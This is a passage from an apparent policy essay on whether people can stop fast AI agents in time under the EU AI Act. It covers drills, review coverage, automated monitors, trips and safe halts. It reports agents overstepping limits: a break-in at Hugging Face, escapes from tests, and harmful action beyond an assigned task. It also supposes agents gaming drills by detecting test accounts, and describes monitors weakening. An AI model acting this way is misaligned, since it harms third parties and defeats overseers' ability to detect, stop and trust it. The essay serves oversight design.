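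The two proposals differ on what should happen when oversight fails the test. Walter says that nobody should rely on such oversight and that the Act should be able to limit or prohibit it. The Parliament Magazine article says that if a system has biases that oversight cannot prevent, nobody should put the system into use in its current form. The second answer is safer for a fast agent, because removing an ineffective overseer corrects the paperwork but leaves the agent running.

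### The dot-guessing experiment

Walter's evidence includes an online experiment from *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025). Participants had 60 seconds to estimate the number of dots in an image containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. In each of 16 rounds, they guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. More accurate guesses earned more money.

The researchers had built a flaw into the algorithm. It counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the average to the whole image, but the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were far too low. Some participants saw an explanation of this method with the three areas marked on the image. Some learned the true number of dots after each round. Others got both kinds of help or neither. The four groups had 1,263 participants in total, and another 302 took part in a follow-up.

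People who saw the explanation and people who learned the right answers both relied less on the algorithm, but only the second group's guesses improved. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), reported that the explanation helped participants recognise the bias but made their performance worse. Evidently, people can know that a system is wrong without knowing what to do about it. In the follow-up, participants had both kinds of help, and they gave the algorithm more weight on images that suited it and less on the others.

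Guessing the number of dots is very different from stopping an agent, since an overseer who sees thousands of files disappearing does not need to estimate how many there are. The researchers are also cautious about how far their absolute results carry over to other tasks. But the finding on feedback is useful because Article 14 provides for understanding and interpretation and does not mention feedback. Someone who watches a reliable agent for months learns almost nothing about whether she would catch a fault. Regular drills would give her that feedback, so they could improve her performance as well as measure it.

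### What a rule for an agent could specify

A performance rule for agents would need several measures, because a company can do well on one and badly on another. The numbers below are only examples for the refund agent. A *seeded fault* is an error that testers introduce on purpose.

| Measure | Possible requirement | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum stop latency | 15 minutes in every drill | Late alerts, slow decisions or queued payments that keep going out |
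| Maximum loss before a halt | €6,000 | An agent that does too much damage within the permitted time |
| Seeded faults caught | At least 90 per cent, by the overseers on an ordinary shift | A screen or workload that hides faults |
| Unnecessary stops | At most one in every 20 shifts | Overseers who pass by stopping everything |
| Drills | Every three months without warning, and after major updates | Skills and equipment that have deteriorated |

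Testers should time the whole stop latency. If they start the clock when the overseer reaches for the button, they leave out detection and decision, which took ten of the twelve minutes in the shop's case. They should also test the people who normally do the job. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a specialist team that visits only for the test reduces neither during normal operation.

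Measuring the share of faults that overseers catch takes many tests. If they catch a share c of all faults, the chance that they catch n in a row is cⁿ. Suppose they catch all 20 faults in a year of drills. Setting c²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives c = 0.86, so testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the overseers catch more than about 86 per cent of faults. To show with the same confidence that they catch more than 95 per cent, they would need 59 catches in a row, or almost three years of drills at the shop's pace. Companies that use the same agent with the same screens and staffing could pool their results.

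At least one large company already asks for some of these times. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires teams to document how long it may take to roll back an entire system "across all endpoints", meaning everywhere it runs, and how long it may take to turn off a feature. Teams must also estimate how long it takes to switch to a fallback after a predictable failure. This suggests that such measurements are practical. However, these provisions set no maximum time, and a rollback time excludes the time before anyone notices the fault.

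### Limiting speed when the stop is slow

When a train cannot be made to stop any quicker, railways run it more slowly. A train's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 160 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 1,400 metres to stop. If the driver has only 1,000 metres between the point where she must brake and the danger, and nobody can improve the brakes or move the signal, the speed limit would have to be about 135 km/h, and lower still once her reaction time is included.

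The same reasoning works for an agent that does harm at a steady rate. If r is the most it can lose per minute, T is its stop latency in minutes and L is the largest acceptable loss, then:

r ≤ L/T

The shop takes 12 minutes to stop its agent, which satisfies the 15-minute limit. But the agent can lose €1,000 a minute, so it could lose €12,000 before it stops, twice the permitted amount. A performance-based rule would let the shop choose how to reduce that loss. It could stop the agent within six minutes or, if its staff can't manage that, cap refunds at €500 a minute (ten refunds of €50). It might also comply by holding each payment temporarily, or by having someone review large batches before they become final.

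The best argument for measured performance is that a limit on losses makes a company justify its agent's speed. If the company wants a faster agent, it must first show that it can stop the agent faster. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes oversight depend on a system's risk and autonomy but does not explicitly address slowing the system down to suit its overseer.

The railway analogy is weaker for choosing the limit. A railway engineer can measure the distance to a signal, but someone has to decide how large a financial loss, or how many wrongly rejected job applicants, to accept. Many harms have no obvious monetary value, which is a reason to set a maximum stop latency as well as a maximum loss.

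### Rare disasters and misleading averages

Performance is easiest to regulate when an inspector can measure it directly, as with smoke from a chimney. Coglianese and Nash note that for rare catastrophes regulators have to rely on predictions. A company can drill its staff on wrong refunds every week, but it cannot gather a record of how they handle an attack on the power grid. It has to simulate the attack, and the simulation includes only what its designers thought of. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their models and data to make their own plans look good.

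Prescribing a button does not remove this uncertainty. Other participants said prescriptive rules could be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how much safety the required device provides. With a poor simulation, outsiders can at least criticise the assumptions. For disasters, regulators should treat a passed drill as weak evidence and require a large safety margin.

An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a company runs 100 drills and stops its agent after one minute in 99 of them, but takes eight hours in the other because nobody notices the problem. The average is 5.8 minutes, so the company would meet a six-minute limit on the average despite a failure that could ruin a customer. The rule should therefore limit the worst result, or at least require the company to report and explain every failure.

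Even a worst-case time limit does not help with a single irreversible act, because the acceptable loss is zero, which makes the permitted rate in the formula zero too. A company that passes drills should therefore still have to block such acts or require approval for them.

### Volkswagen and the gaming of tests

Companies can also optimise for the test. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, describes how Volkswagen put software in nearly half a million diesel vehicles that sensed an emissions test and switched on controls that were off in normal driving. American law already banned such "defeat devices", but the company evaded the American standard for seven years, according to Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*,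 compare the case with an earlier scandal in 1998, in which makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million.

A provider could do the same with an agent that slows down when it detects the fake customer accounts used in a drill. A deployer could put its most alert employee on duty. Unannounced drills during normal operation would make both harder, and investigators could compare drill times with logs of real incidents. A large gap, such as two minutes in drills and forty in real incidents, would mean the drills were flawed.

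Honest companies can also defeat the purpose of a test. The Regulatory Review essay describes an American rule that required medicine containers children could not open. Many adults could not open them easily either, so some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. The first air-bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Similarly, if a rule rewarded only quick stops, overseers could start halting an agent at every odd message, or engineers could cut its power in the middle of a payment. The table therefore includes unnecessary stops, and testers should also check what state a stop leaves the system in.

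Advocates of measured performance also have little evidence for their approach. The organisers of the 2002 workshop searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. Fifteen years later, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards largely theoretical. Demanding proof that human oversight works is awkward when the proposed replacement has so little proof behind it. To test stop mandates, regulators could begin with a few uses where they can time stops easily, and compare incidents before and after the mandate takes effect.

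### Small companies

Langer and colleagues note that empirical tests need people trained in research methods. A bank can hire psychologists to design drills, but a dentist who uses an AI agent to manage appointments cannot. The researchers also note that results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often companies should repeat the tests, for instance whether to do so each time the software or the staff change. Some small firms would prefer a law that specifies exactly what they must do.

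*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) recommends replacing rigid parts of the AI Act with performance-based criteria, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. But it also reports concern about disproportionate burdens on smaller firms, which badly designed tests would increase.

One solution is an equivalence clause, which Coglianese and Nash describe as a way of combining the two approaches. The law prescribes a default, and a company may depart from it if it proves that its own method works as well. A dentist could use a provider's standard set-up, with a stop button and a low limit on how many appointments the agent can change per hour. The provider would have tested that set-up once for all its customers. A large company that wanted to run the agent at full speed would have to pay for drills to test its own method.

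### Keeping the button as well

Under a rule that required only measured performance, a company might pass every drill with automatic trips and then remove the stop button to save money. The agent would stop quickly whenever it made one of the errors the testers had seeded. If it did something nobody had predicted, an employee might see the problem and have no way to stop the agent. This is the main reason to require the button as well as the test.

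A button is also fairly cheap to provide when the company controls the system. Workshop participants suggested that prescribing a design can be the better choice when the risk is high and the technology is known to work. They also pointed to an American rule on passenger trains that combines a prescribed design with a performance standard. It requires carriages with sections that absorb the force of a crash, and it sets how much of the force those sections must absorb in tests.

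Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt it, along with fallbacks that do not depend on AI in case the stop fails. The duty covers a gap in performance testing, because several companies may control different parts of an agent's work. A deployer can show in a drill that it halts its own part in two minutes while a task the agent started on another company's server keeps running. Either the drill has to include that server or the server's owner needs a separate duty to be able to stop the task.

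Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with empirical tests, for example by running the tests when the checklist leaves the answer unclear. This would be too lenient for fast agents, since the checklist may give a clear answer even when the oversight is useless. It would be better to require a timed drill wherever an agent can do serious harm within minutes, and to leave the checklist for slower systems whose mistakes people can reverse. A company that fails the drill should have to slow its agent down until it passes, and keep the button in the meantime.

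## Whether a person can notice and decide in time

An overseer's ability to keep up with AI agents depends on how many actions she has to look at. She may see everything one agent does while editing a document, but she will see only a small fraction of what ten agents do on a company's servers. In the second case, she needs either a reliable alarm or limits that hold while nobody is looking.

### How fast agents work and how closely people watch

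Some of the best public measurements come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and almost a million individual actions by agents that customers run on its models. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Users may or may not have been watching during these long turns.

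People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. It asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

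That is plausible, but most of these interruptions do not resemble emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that people can redirect an agent during ordinary work, but they do not measure how often people would catch a dangerous action. Experienced users may also interrupt more simply because they attempt harder tasks.

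Human involvement also falls as tasks get more complex. When customers ran agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model used to classify the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

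Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a user's prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The agent also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. A prompt produced about five actions and 600 words in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions, so the users best able to check the agent's work also had the most to check.

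Neither study reports actions per minute. Ten actions in 45 seconds would be about 13 a minute, but that combines an average from one sample with a median from another. The true average rate is probably lower, because a few very long turns raise the average duration well above the median.

The figures also leave out much of the activity that worries critics. The second study excludes sessions with no user involved, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session for agents that customers build, so its data do not show how many agents one employee supervises. That number can be very large, since OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

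### What a person can read and follow

The psychologist Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies in 2019 and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so 2,400 words take about ten minutes. Users can skim, and they can often run a program to see whether it works, but they are likely to miss subtle faults if they hurry. SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews at the technology firm Cisco and found that people who reviewed more than 450 lines of code an hour, or seven to eight a minute, usually caught fewer defects than average.

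Attention also fades over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Someone who oversees a reliable agent has a similar job, except that the faults may be weeks apart. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that overseers get used to anomalies. If an odd warning appears every morning and nothing bad follows, the overseer will probably ignore it on the morning when it matters.

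An overseer who has been doing something else must also work out what the agent is doing. In 2011, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber examined about 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers resumed editing within a minute of an interruption only about a tenth of the time. Those programmers were returning to their own work, whereas the overseer has to understand steps that an agent chose. However, she can press stop before she understands the fault if she can see that something is badly wrong.

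These studies are about readers, code reviewers, people monitoring dials, and programmers, and overseeing agents may be easier or harder than those tasks. They show that one person cannot read everything several busy agents produce, but not exactly how many agents one person can manage.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that a person can review:

coverage = actions she can review per minute / actions taken per minute

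Suppose ten agents each take 12 actions a minute and a reviewer can judge four actions a minute in total. Together the agents take 120 actions a minute, so the reviewer can judge 3.3 per cent of them. Over an eight-hour shift, she judges 1,920 actions and leaves 55,680 unreviewed.

| Agents | Actions per minute | Coverage by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 120 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0.33% |
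| 1,200 | 14,400 | 0.03% |

Twelve actions a minute is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If each agent took only three actions a minute, ten agents would still take 30, and coverage would be 13 per cent.

To review every action the ten agents take, the company would need 30 reviewers or would have to slow each agent to one action every two and a half minutes. Few companies would buy agents if they had to do either. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing just the overall pattern often reveals harm only after it has happened.

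Anthropic similarly argues that regulation requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer approvals, but it is right about most programming work, because a user can test a change and undo it. It also notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

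Coverage measures only what an overseer has time to judge. She may still judge it wrongly, for instance because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

### When a person can miss most actions

Low coverage is tolerable when a fault repeats and each instance does little harm. If the reviewer picks actions at random, she has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing any particular one. The chance that she sees at least one of k faulty actions is:

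1 − (29/30)^k

She has a better than even chance after 21 faulty actions and a 95 per cent chance after 89. If one of the ten agents gets all 12 of its actions each minute wrong, it reaches 89 in about seven and a half minutes. If each action is a wrong refund of €50, the shop would have lost an annoying but survivable €4,450 by then.

Scattered faults take longer to notice. If one action in a thousand is wrong across all ten agents, 89 faults take more than 12 hours to accumulate. If she also recognises only half of the faults she sees, she needs 179 for the same 95 per cent chance, which takes about 25 hours. By then, stopping the agents may prevent little of the harm.

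Alerts can help a reviewer much more than faster reading can. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, so the ten agents take about six such actions in a shift. A monitoring program flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless actions. The reviewer then gets about 1,150 false alarms and five real ones, or roughly 2.4 alerts a minute. She has time to judge them all, and she sees 90 per cent of the harmful actions instead of 3.3 per cent. If the program wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless actions, she would get 4.8 alerts a minute and could not keep up. Even at 2 per cent, more than 99 per cent of her alerts are false, so she will be tempted to dismiss them all.

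A single irreversible action is different because there is no later instance to catch. If an agent's only mistake is to delete the sole copy of an archive, a randomly chosen check has a 96.7 per cent chance of missing it. A check after the deletion can't bring the archive back, so the action needs to be blocked or to require approval beforehand.

Requiring approval beforehand may be practical if it applies only to irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. If that share holds for the ten agents, they take about one irreversible action a minute, and the reviewer can judge four actions a minute. She could therefore judge every irreversible action before it happens, even though she could review only a thirtieth of all actions.

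The difficulty is picking out the right actions. There would be about 460 irreversible ones in a shift, and a filter that missed one in a hundred would let through four or five with no human check. Anthropic's figure also depends on a model's classification of each action, and half the actions in its sample were in software engineering. A hospital or a bank might have many more actions that it can't undo. Someone who approves 460 actions a shift will probably stop reading them carefully, so it would be better to ask her only about the irreversible actions that could do serious damage.

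### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in shows that the people able to stop an agent may not be the ones who notice it. According to Perez, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity", so the victim's defence was partly automated.

OpenAI took four days to recognise that the agents behind the break-in were its own. It controlled the agents and could have halted them, but a faster stop button would have made no difference because OpenAI did not know that it needed to use one. Hugging Face ended the break-in without OpenAI's help, so the four days are not its stop latency. If Hugging Face had failed, however, the agents could have kept running until OpenAI recognised them. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute takes about 69,000 in four days.

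Hugging Face, by contrast, knew about the attack and could protect its own systems, but it could not switch off agents belonging to an unknown company. Requiring operators to have a stop button does not help an outsider who sees the harm first. Operators could at least publish an emergency contact and keep records that let them match a victim's report to a particular agent within minutes. Drills could test this too, by having an outsider report a fault.

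Hugging Face's staff took part in a successful defence, so the case doesn't show that people are always too slow. But they were watching their own network for intruders, a much narrower task than following everything 1,200 agents do.

### Automated monitors

The usual response to low coverage is to have software do the monitoring. *Monitorability* is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering either automated safeguards or a review by a person. Developers now commonly use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor examines the other agent's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them.

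This kind of monitor can read 120 actions a minute, and the company can run more copies if it needs to read 14,400. It can also block an action before it takes effect, which a person reading a log cannot. But it makes mistakes too, and it may share the blind spots of the agent it watches if both run on the same model.

AISI had to balance false alarms against missed cases in its own tests. Its staff revised a cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. They still treat its count as a minimum because it may miss some cases. In one test, an agent's attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside set off a security alert, and no damage resulted. That is encouraging, but an agent that sets off an ordinary security alarm is easier to catch than one whose every step looks routine.

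Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make agents monitorable as AISI tested advanced models before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A company should not assume that a monitor which caught 90 per cent of harmful actions with last year's model will do so with this year's, though the finding doesn't mean that monitors have stopped working. In the example above, a fall from 90 to 50 per cent would leave three harmful actions a day unflagged, and the only sign the reviewer would see is slightly fewer alerts. The company should test the monitor again whenever it changes the model.

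After agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. The second claim is slightly overstated, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot issue refunds, whether or not anyone sees it try. But Verma is right that a company needs a way to find out when a barrier has failed.

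### Automatic trips and the law

An automatic trip stops a system without waiting for a person. Suppose the shop's refund agent normally issues at most five refunds a minute, and the shop sets the trip at ten. When the agent starts issuing 20, the trip fires within a minute. Halting the agent and clearing the queue take another two minutes, so the shop loses about €3,000 instead of the €12,000 it lost when an employee had to notice and decide.

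The same trip would never fire if the agent issued eight wrong refunds a minute. These would cost €400 a minute, or €192,000 over the day. A lower threshold would catch the fault but would also halt the agent on busy days when nothing was wrong. Someone who checked four refunds a minute would almost certainly find it within a couple of minutes, because every refund she looked at would be wrong. The shop should have both the trip and a person checking refunds, since the trip works best on sudden faults and the person has more time to catch those that stay below its threshold.

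Whether a trip counts as human oversight depends on how people are involved. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight as a human activity of monitoring and intervening, typically while the system is running. By that definition, a trip that stops the system with nobody involved is a useful safeguard but not human oversight.

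The AI Act leads to much the same answer, since it requires an overseer who can intervene while the system is in use. But in her seminar talk, the law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed operational constraints built into the system among the measures a provider may choose. A provider can therefore probably present a trip as one of its oversight measures, but it would still need a person who can interrupt the system. Guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office might have settled the matter, but the office had published none as of early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

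Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, and an automatic trip that works in one second can prevent more harm than a person who needs ten minutes. That is a good reason to require trips for fast systems, but someone still has to handle unforeseen faults and decide whether the agent may run again. The most sensible arrangement is for the trip to stop the agent and alert the overseer at the same moment. She then has time to think, and a mistaken stop causes only a delay, provided that halting the agent is itself safe.

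### Setting limits before the run

Someone has to choose the trip's threshold, and that person has a kind of control even if she is asleep when the trip fires. Baum and colleagues build a theory around this idea, which they call *anticipatory oversight*. Before an agent starts, people set the conditions under which it may act, and they revise those conditions after seeing what it did.

Their argument draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machines. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring gets harder as the machine becomes more autonomous, so the supervisor should shift effort to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

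The person in charge writes what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which for the refund agent might look like this:

- *Purposes*: settle valid refund requests, and put accuracy before speed.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: pay only to the card the customer used, and never more than €50 without approval.
- *Considerations*: treat similar complaints alike, and give vulnerable customers more time to send evidence.
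- *Escalation triggers*: hand over to an employee when a request fits no known category or refunds reach twice their usual rate.

A written agenda alone does not restrain an agent. The company can train the agent to follow it, build checks into the agent's decision-making, or put barriers outside the agent, such as limits on which systems it can reach. For the €50 limit, a barrier in the payment system is much safer than an instruction because it holds even if the agent ignores or misreads the instruction.

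Anticipatory oversight can also deal with harm that builds up through individually reasonable decisions, which a stop button handles badly. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that processes dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, most of the meetings it declines are with students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Nobody watching the individual refusals would have pressed stop. The research leader could prevent the pattern by telling the agent to refer every supervision request to her. If she hadn't thought of that, she could find the problem in the week's records and change the agenda.

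AISI now relies partly on limits of this kind. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their assigned task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), has since tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI evidently did not think either limits or monitoring would be enough alone.

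A weakness of anticipatory oversight is that people have to predict what might go wrong. A trigger for unfamiliar situations helps only if something recognises them as unfamiliar. Some evidence suggests that agents can do this themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. But Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments. An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask at all, so the most important limits should not depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

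Anticipatory oversight could also become mere paperwork. Baum and colleagues admit that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, and that their framework makes this illusion easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. By their definition of control, an agent follows a limit only if changing the limit would change its behavior. An inspector could test this by lowering the refund limit from €50 to €40 without warning and submitting a request for €45. If the agent pays it without approval, it isn't following the written limit.

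Fairness is also a concern, because Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. By "answerable" they mean that she owes an explanation. They treat blame as a separate matter that depends on whether she can justify or excuse what happened. An employer may ignore that distinction and use her as a liability sponge. It would be safer to make the company answerable, especially since its policies may dictate much of what she can write.

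Baum and colleagues argue that their approach fits Article 14 because inspecting the agent's records helps people understand and monitor it, and triggers and handovers let them override or interrupt it. Writing the agenda would mostly be the deployer's job, and the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it. They leave open whether a deployer that writes its own agenda might change a system so much that the deployer takes on the provider's legal duties.

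Baum and colleagues do not claim that limits set in advance can replace an overseer. If oversight has to take place during use, someone must still be available to respond when the agent reaches an escalation trigger, and quickly enough for the response to matter. They also doubt that current agents can reliably follow the kind of agenda they describe. Where effective oversight depends on agents following one, they think companies should postpone using agents for high-risk work until the agents can do so reliably.

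## What a safe halt means for an agent stopped mid-task

Even when an overseer or an automatic trip stops an agent promptly, the interrupted task can still cause problems. A bank that already has the agent's payment instruction may send the money three hours later, or half a batch of customer records may be in two databases at once. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", which stopping the program may not achieve. A *safe halted state* is one in which the interrupted system causes no further harm and people can inspect, resume or reverse its unfinished work.

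### Robots and chemical plants

Machine builders have long treated stopping and safety as separate problems. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sets out three ways to stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms:

- Category 0: remove the power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to a halt in a controlled way, then remove the power.
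- Category 2: bring the machine to a halt in a controlled way and leave the power on.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes cutting the power to a robot arm as an uncontrolled stop. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, and an arm carrying a sheet of glass could swing into someone beside it. In a controlled stop, the arm stays on its path. Universal Robots cuts the power immediately when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault. This makes sense because a controlled stop requires a working control system.

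The standard allows different kinds of stop for different machines. According to the motor manufacturer Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a risk evaluation of the particular machine must determine which kind to use.

In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. As Perez explains, a refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, towards a safe state that engineers defined beforehand. Under American workplace law, even when a court halts an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, the shutdown must be able to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner".

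Shutdown equipment needs protection too. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit its own shutdown software creates a similar weakness.

### An agent that moves records and pays invoices

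Nannini and colleagues describe finance agents that extract data from invoices, check them against purchase orders and trigger payments, using accounting software, email and connections to banks. Suppose a wholesaler runs such an agent and also has it move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies 100 records at a time, then deletes the originals. About every five minutes it also pays an invoice: it sends the bank an instruction, waits for confirmation, marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier.

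At 2 p.m. an employee notices that the agent is taking bank details from the invoices instead of the company's supplier list, so anyone who sends a forged invoice can collect the money. She presses stop. By then the agent has moved 62 batches of records. In the next batch it has copied all 100 records but deleted only 40 of the originals. It has paid 17 invoices and told the bank to pay an eighteenth, for €8,000, but the bank has not yet confirmed that payment. It has also scheduled three payments, totaling €21,000, for 5 p.m.

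| | After an immediate kill | After a controlled stop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 60 exist in both databases | The batch is complete, with no duplicates |
| Eighteenth invoice | The bank has paid it, but the accounts show it as unpaid | The accounts match the bank |
| Scheduled payments | They go out at 5 p.m. | The bank has cancelled them |
| Access to the bank | The agent's credentials still work | The credentials no longer work |
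| Log | The last few actions may be missing | The log is complete, with a copy elsewhere |
| First 17 invoices | The money has gone | The money has gone |

The immediate kill leaves problems that will surface later. If a customer changes her address that afternoon, the change may reach only one of her two records. If someone restarts the agent the next morning, it will find the eighteenth invoice unpaid and may pay it again.

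A controlled stop is also risky because the wholesaler would be trusting a faulty agent to clean up its own work. An agent that has been paying strangers should not decide which payments to cancel. A small conventional program with its own access to the bank and the databases could do the cleanup more safely.

The employee also doesn't have to stop everything the same way. She can cut the agent's access to the bank at once and let the conventional program finish the batch of records. Pausing the agent with its access intact, much like halting a machine with the power on, would be suitable if she needs to check which of two addresses is correct, but reckless if she suspects fraud.

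Sometimes an immediate kill is better in every respect than a controlled stop. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 500 records a minute, and each costs €10 to restore. A controlled stop that lets the deletion run for another two minutes would cost €10,000. An immediate kill that leaves €2,000 worth of cleanup would cost €8,000 less.

### Six places to interrupt the agent

An AI model only produces output, such as an instruction to pay an invoice. A separate program, which holds the passwords and connections, carries the instruction out. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers, so there are several places to intervene, and Perez identifies six.

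| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone, or another program, may start the agent again elsewhere |
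| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to other services already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work already passed to other systems; existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Work on other companies' systems; the power cut may also damage the log |

CSET's levels of intervention, from chips to networks, help an official decide how broadly to act. Perez's list is more useful for working out what a halt leaves running. The wholesaler controls the connection to the bank and perhaps the program's server, so it should start with those. Shutting down the model provider's servers would cut off every other customer and still leave the wholesaler's program running.

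The list isn't complete. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to disrupt them.

No law that Perez examined provides for stopping a system in several of these places at once. None in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not cover their duties to one another when the system has to stop. The wholesaler should settle those duties by contract before the agent makes its first payment, including whom to call at the bank and how quickly the bank will cancel a scheduled transfer.

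Some effects remain whichever of the six the employee chooses. A halt does not recall an email, return a payment or restore a changed record. Disclosure is especially hard to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether people can reverse them, and it treats disclosure separately. If the agent has emailed customer records to the wrong supplier, the wholesaler can ask the supplier to delete them, but anyone there who has read them will still know what was in them.

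Perez therefore proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. If the bank held every transfer for an hour, the employee could still cancel about a dozen of the agent's payments after pressing stop. Deleted records could stay recoverable for a month at little cost. Perez would make exceptions where delay is dangerous, as it might be for an emergency order of medicine.

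### Stop commands that do not stop everything

The wholesaler's software may report that the agent has stopped while the agent's last action is still running. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six software frameworks that developers use to build agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and kits from OpenAI and Microsoft. The main tests used tiny programs with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework.

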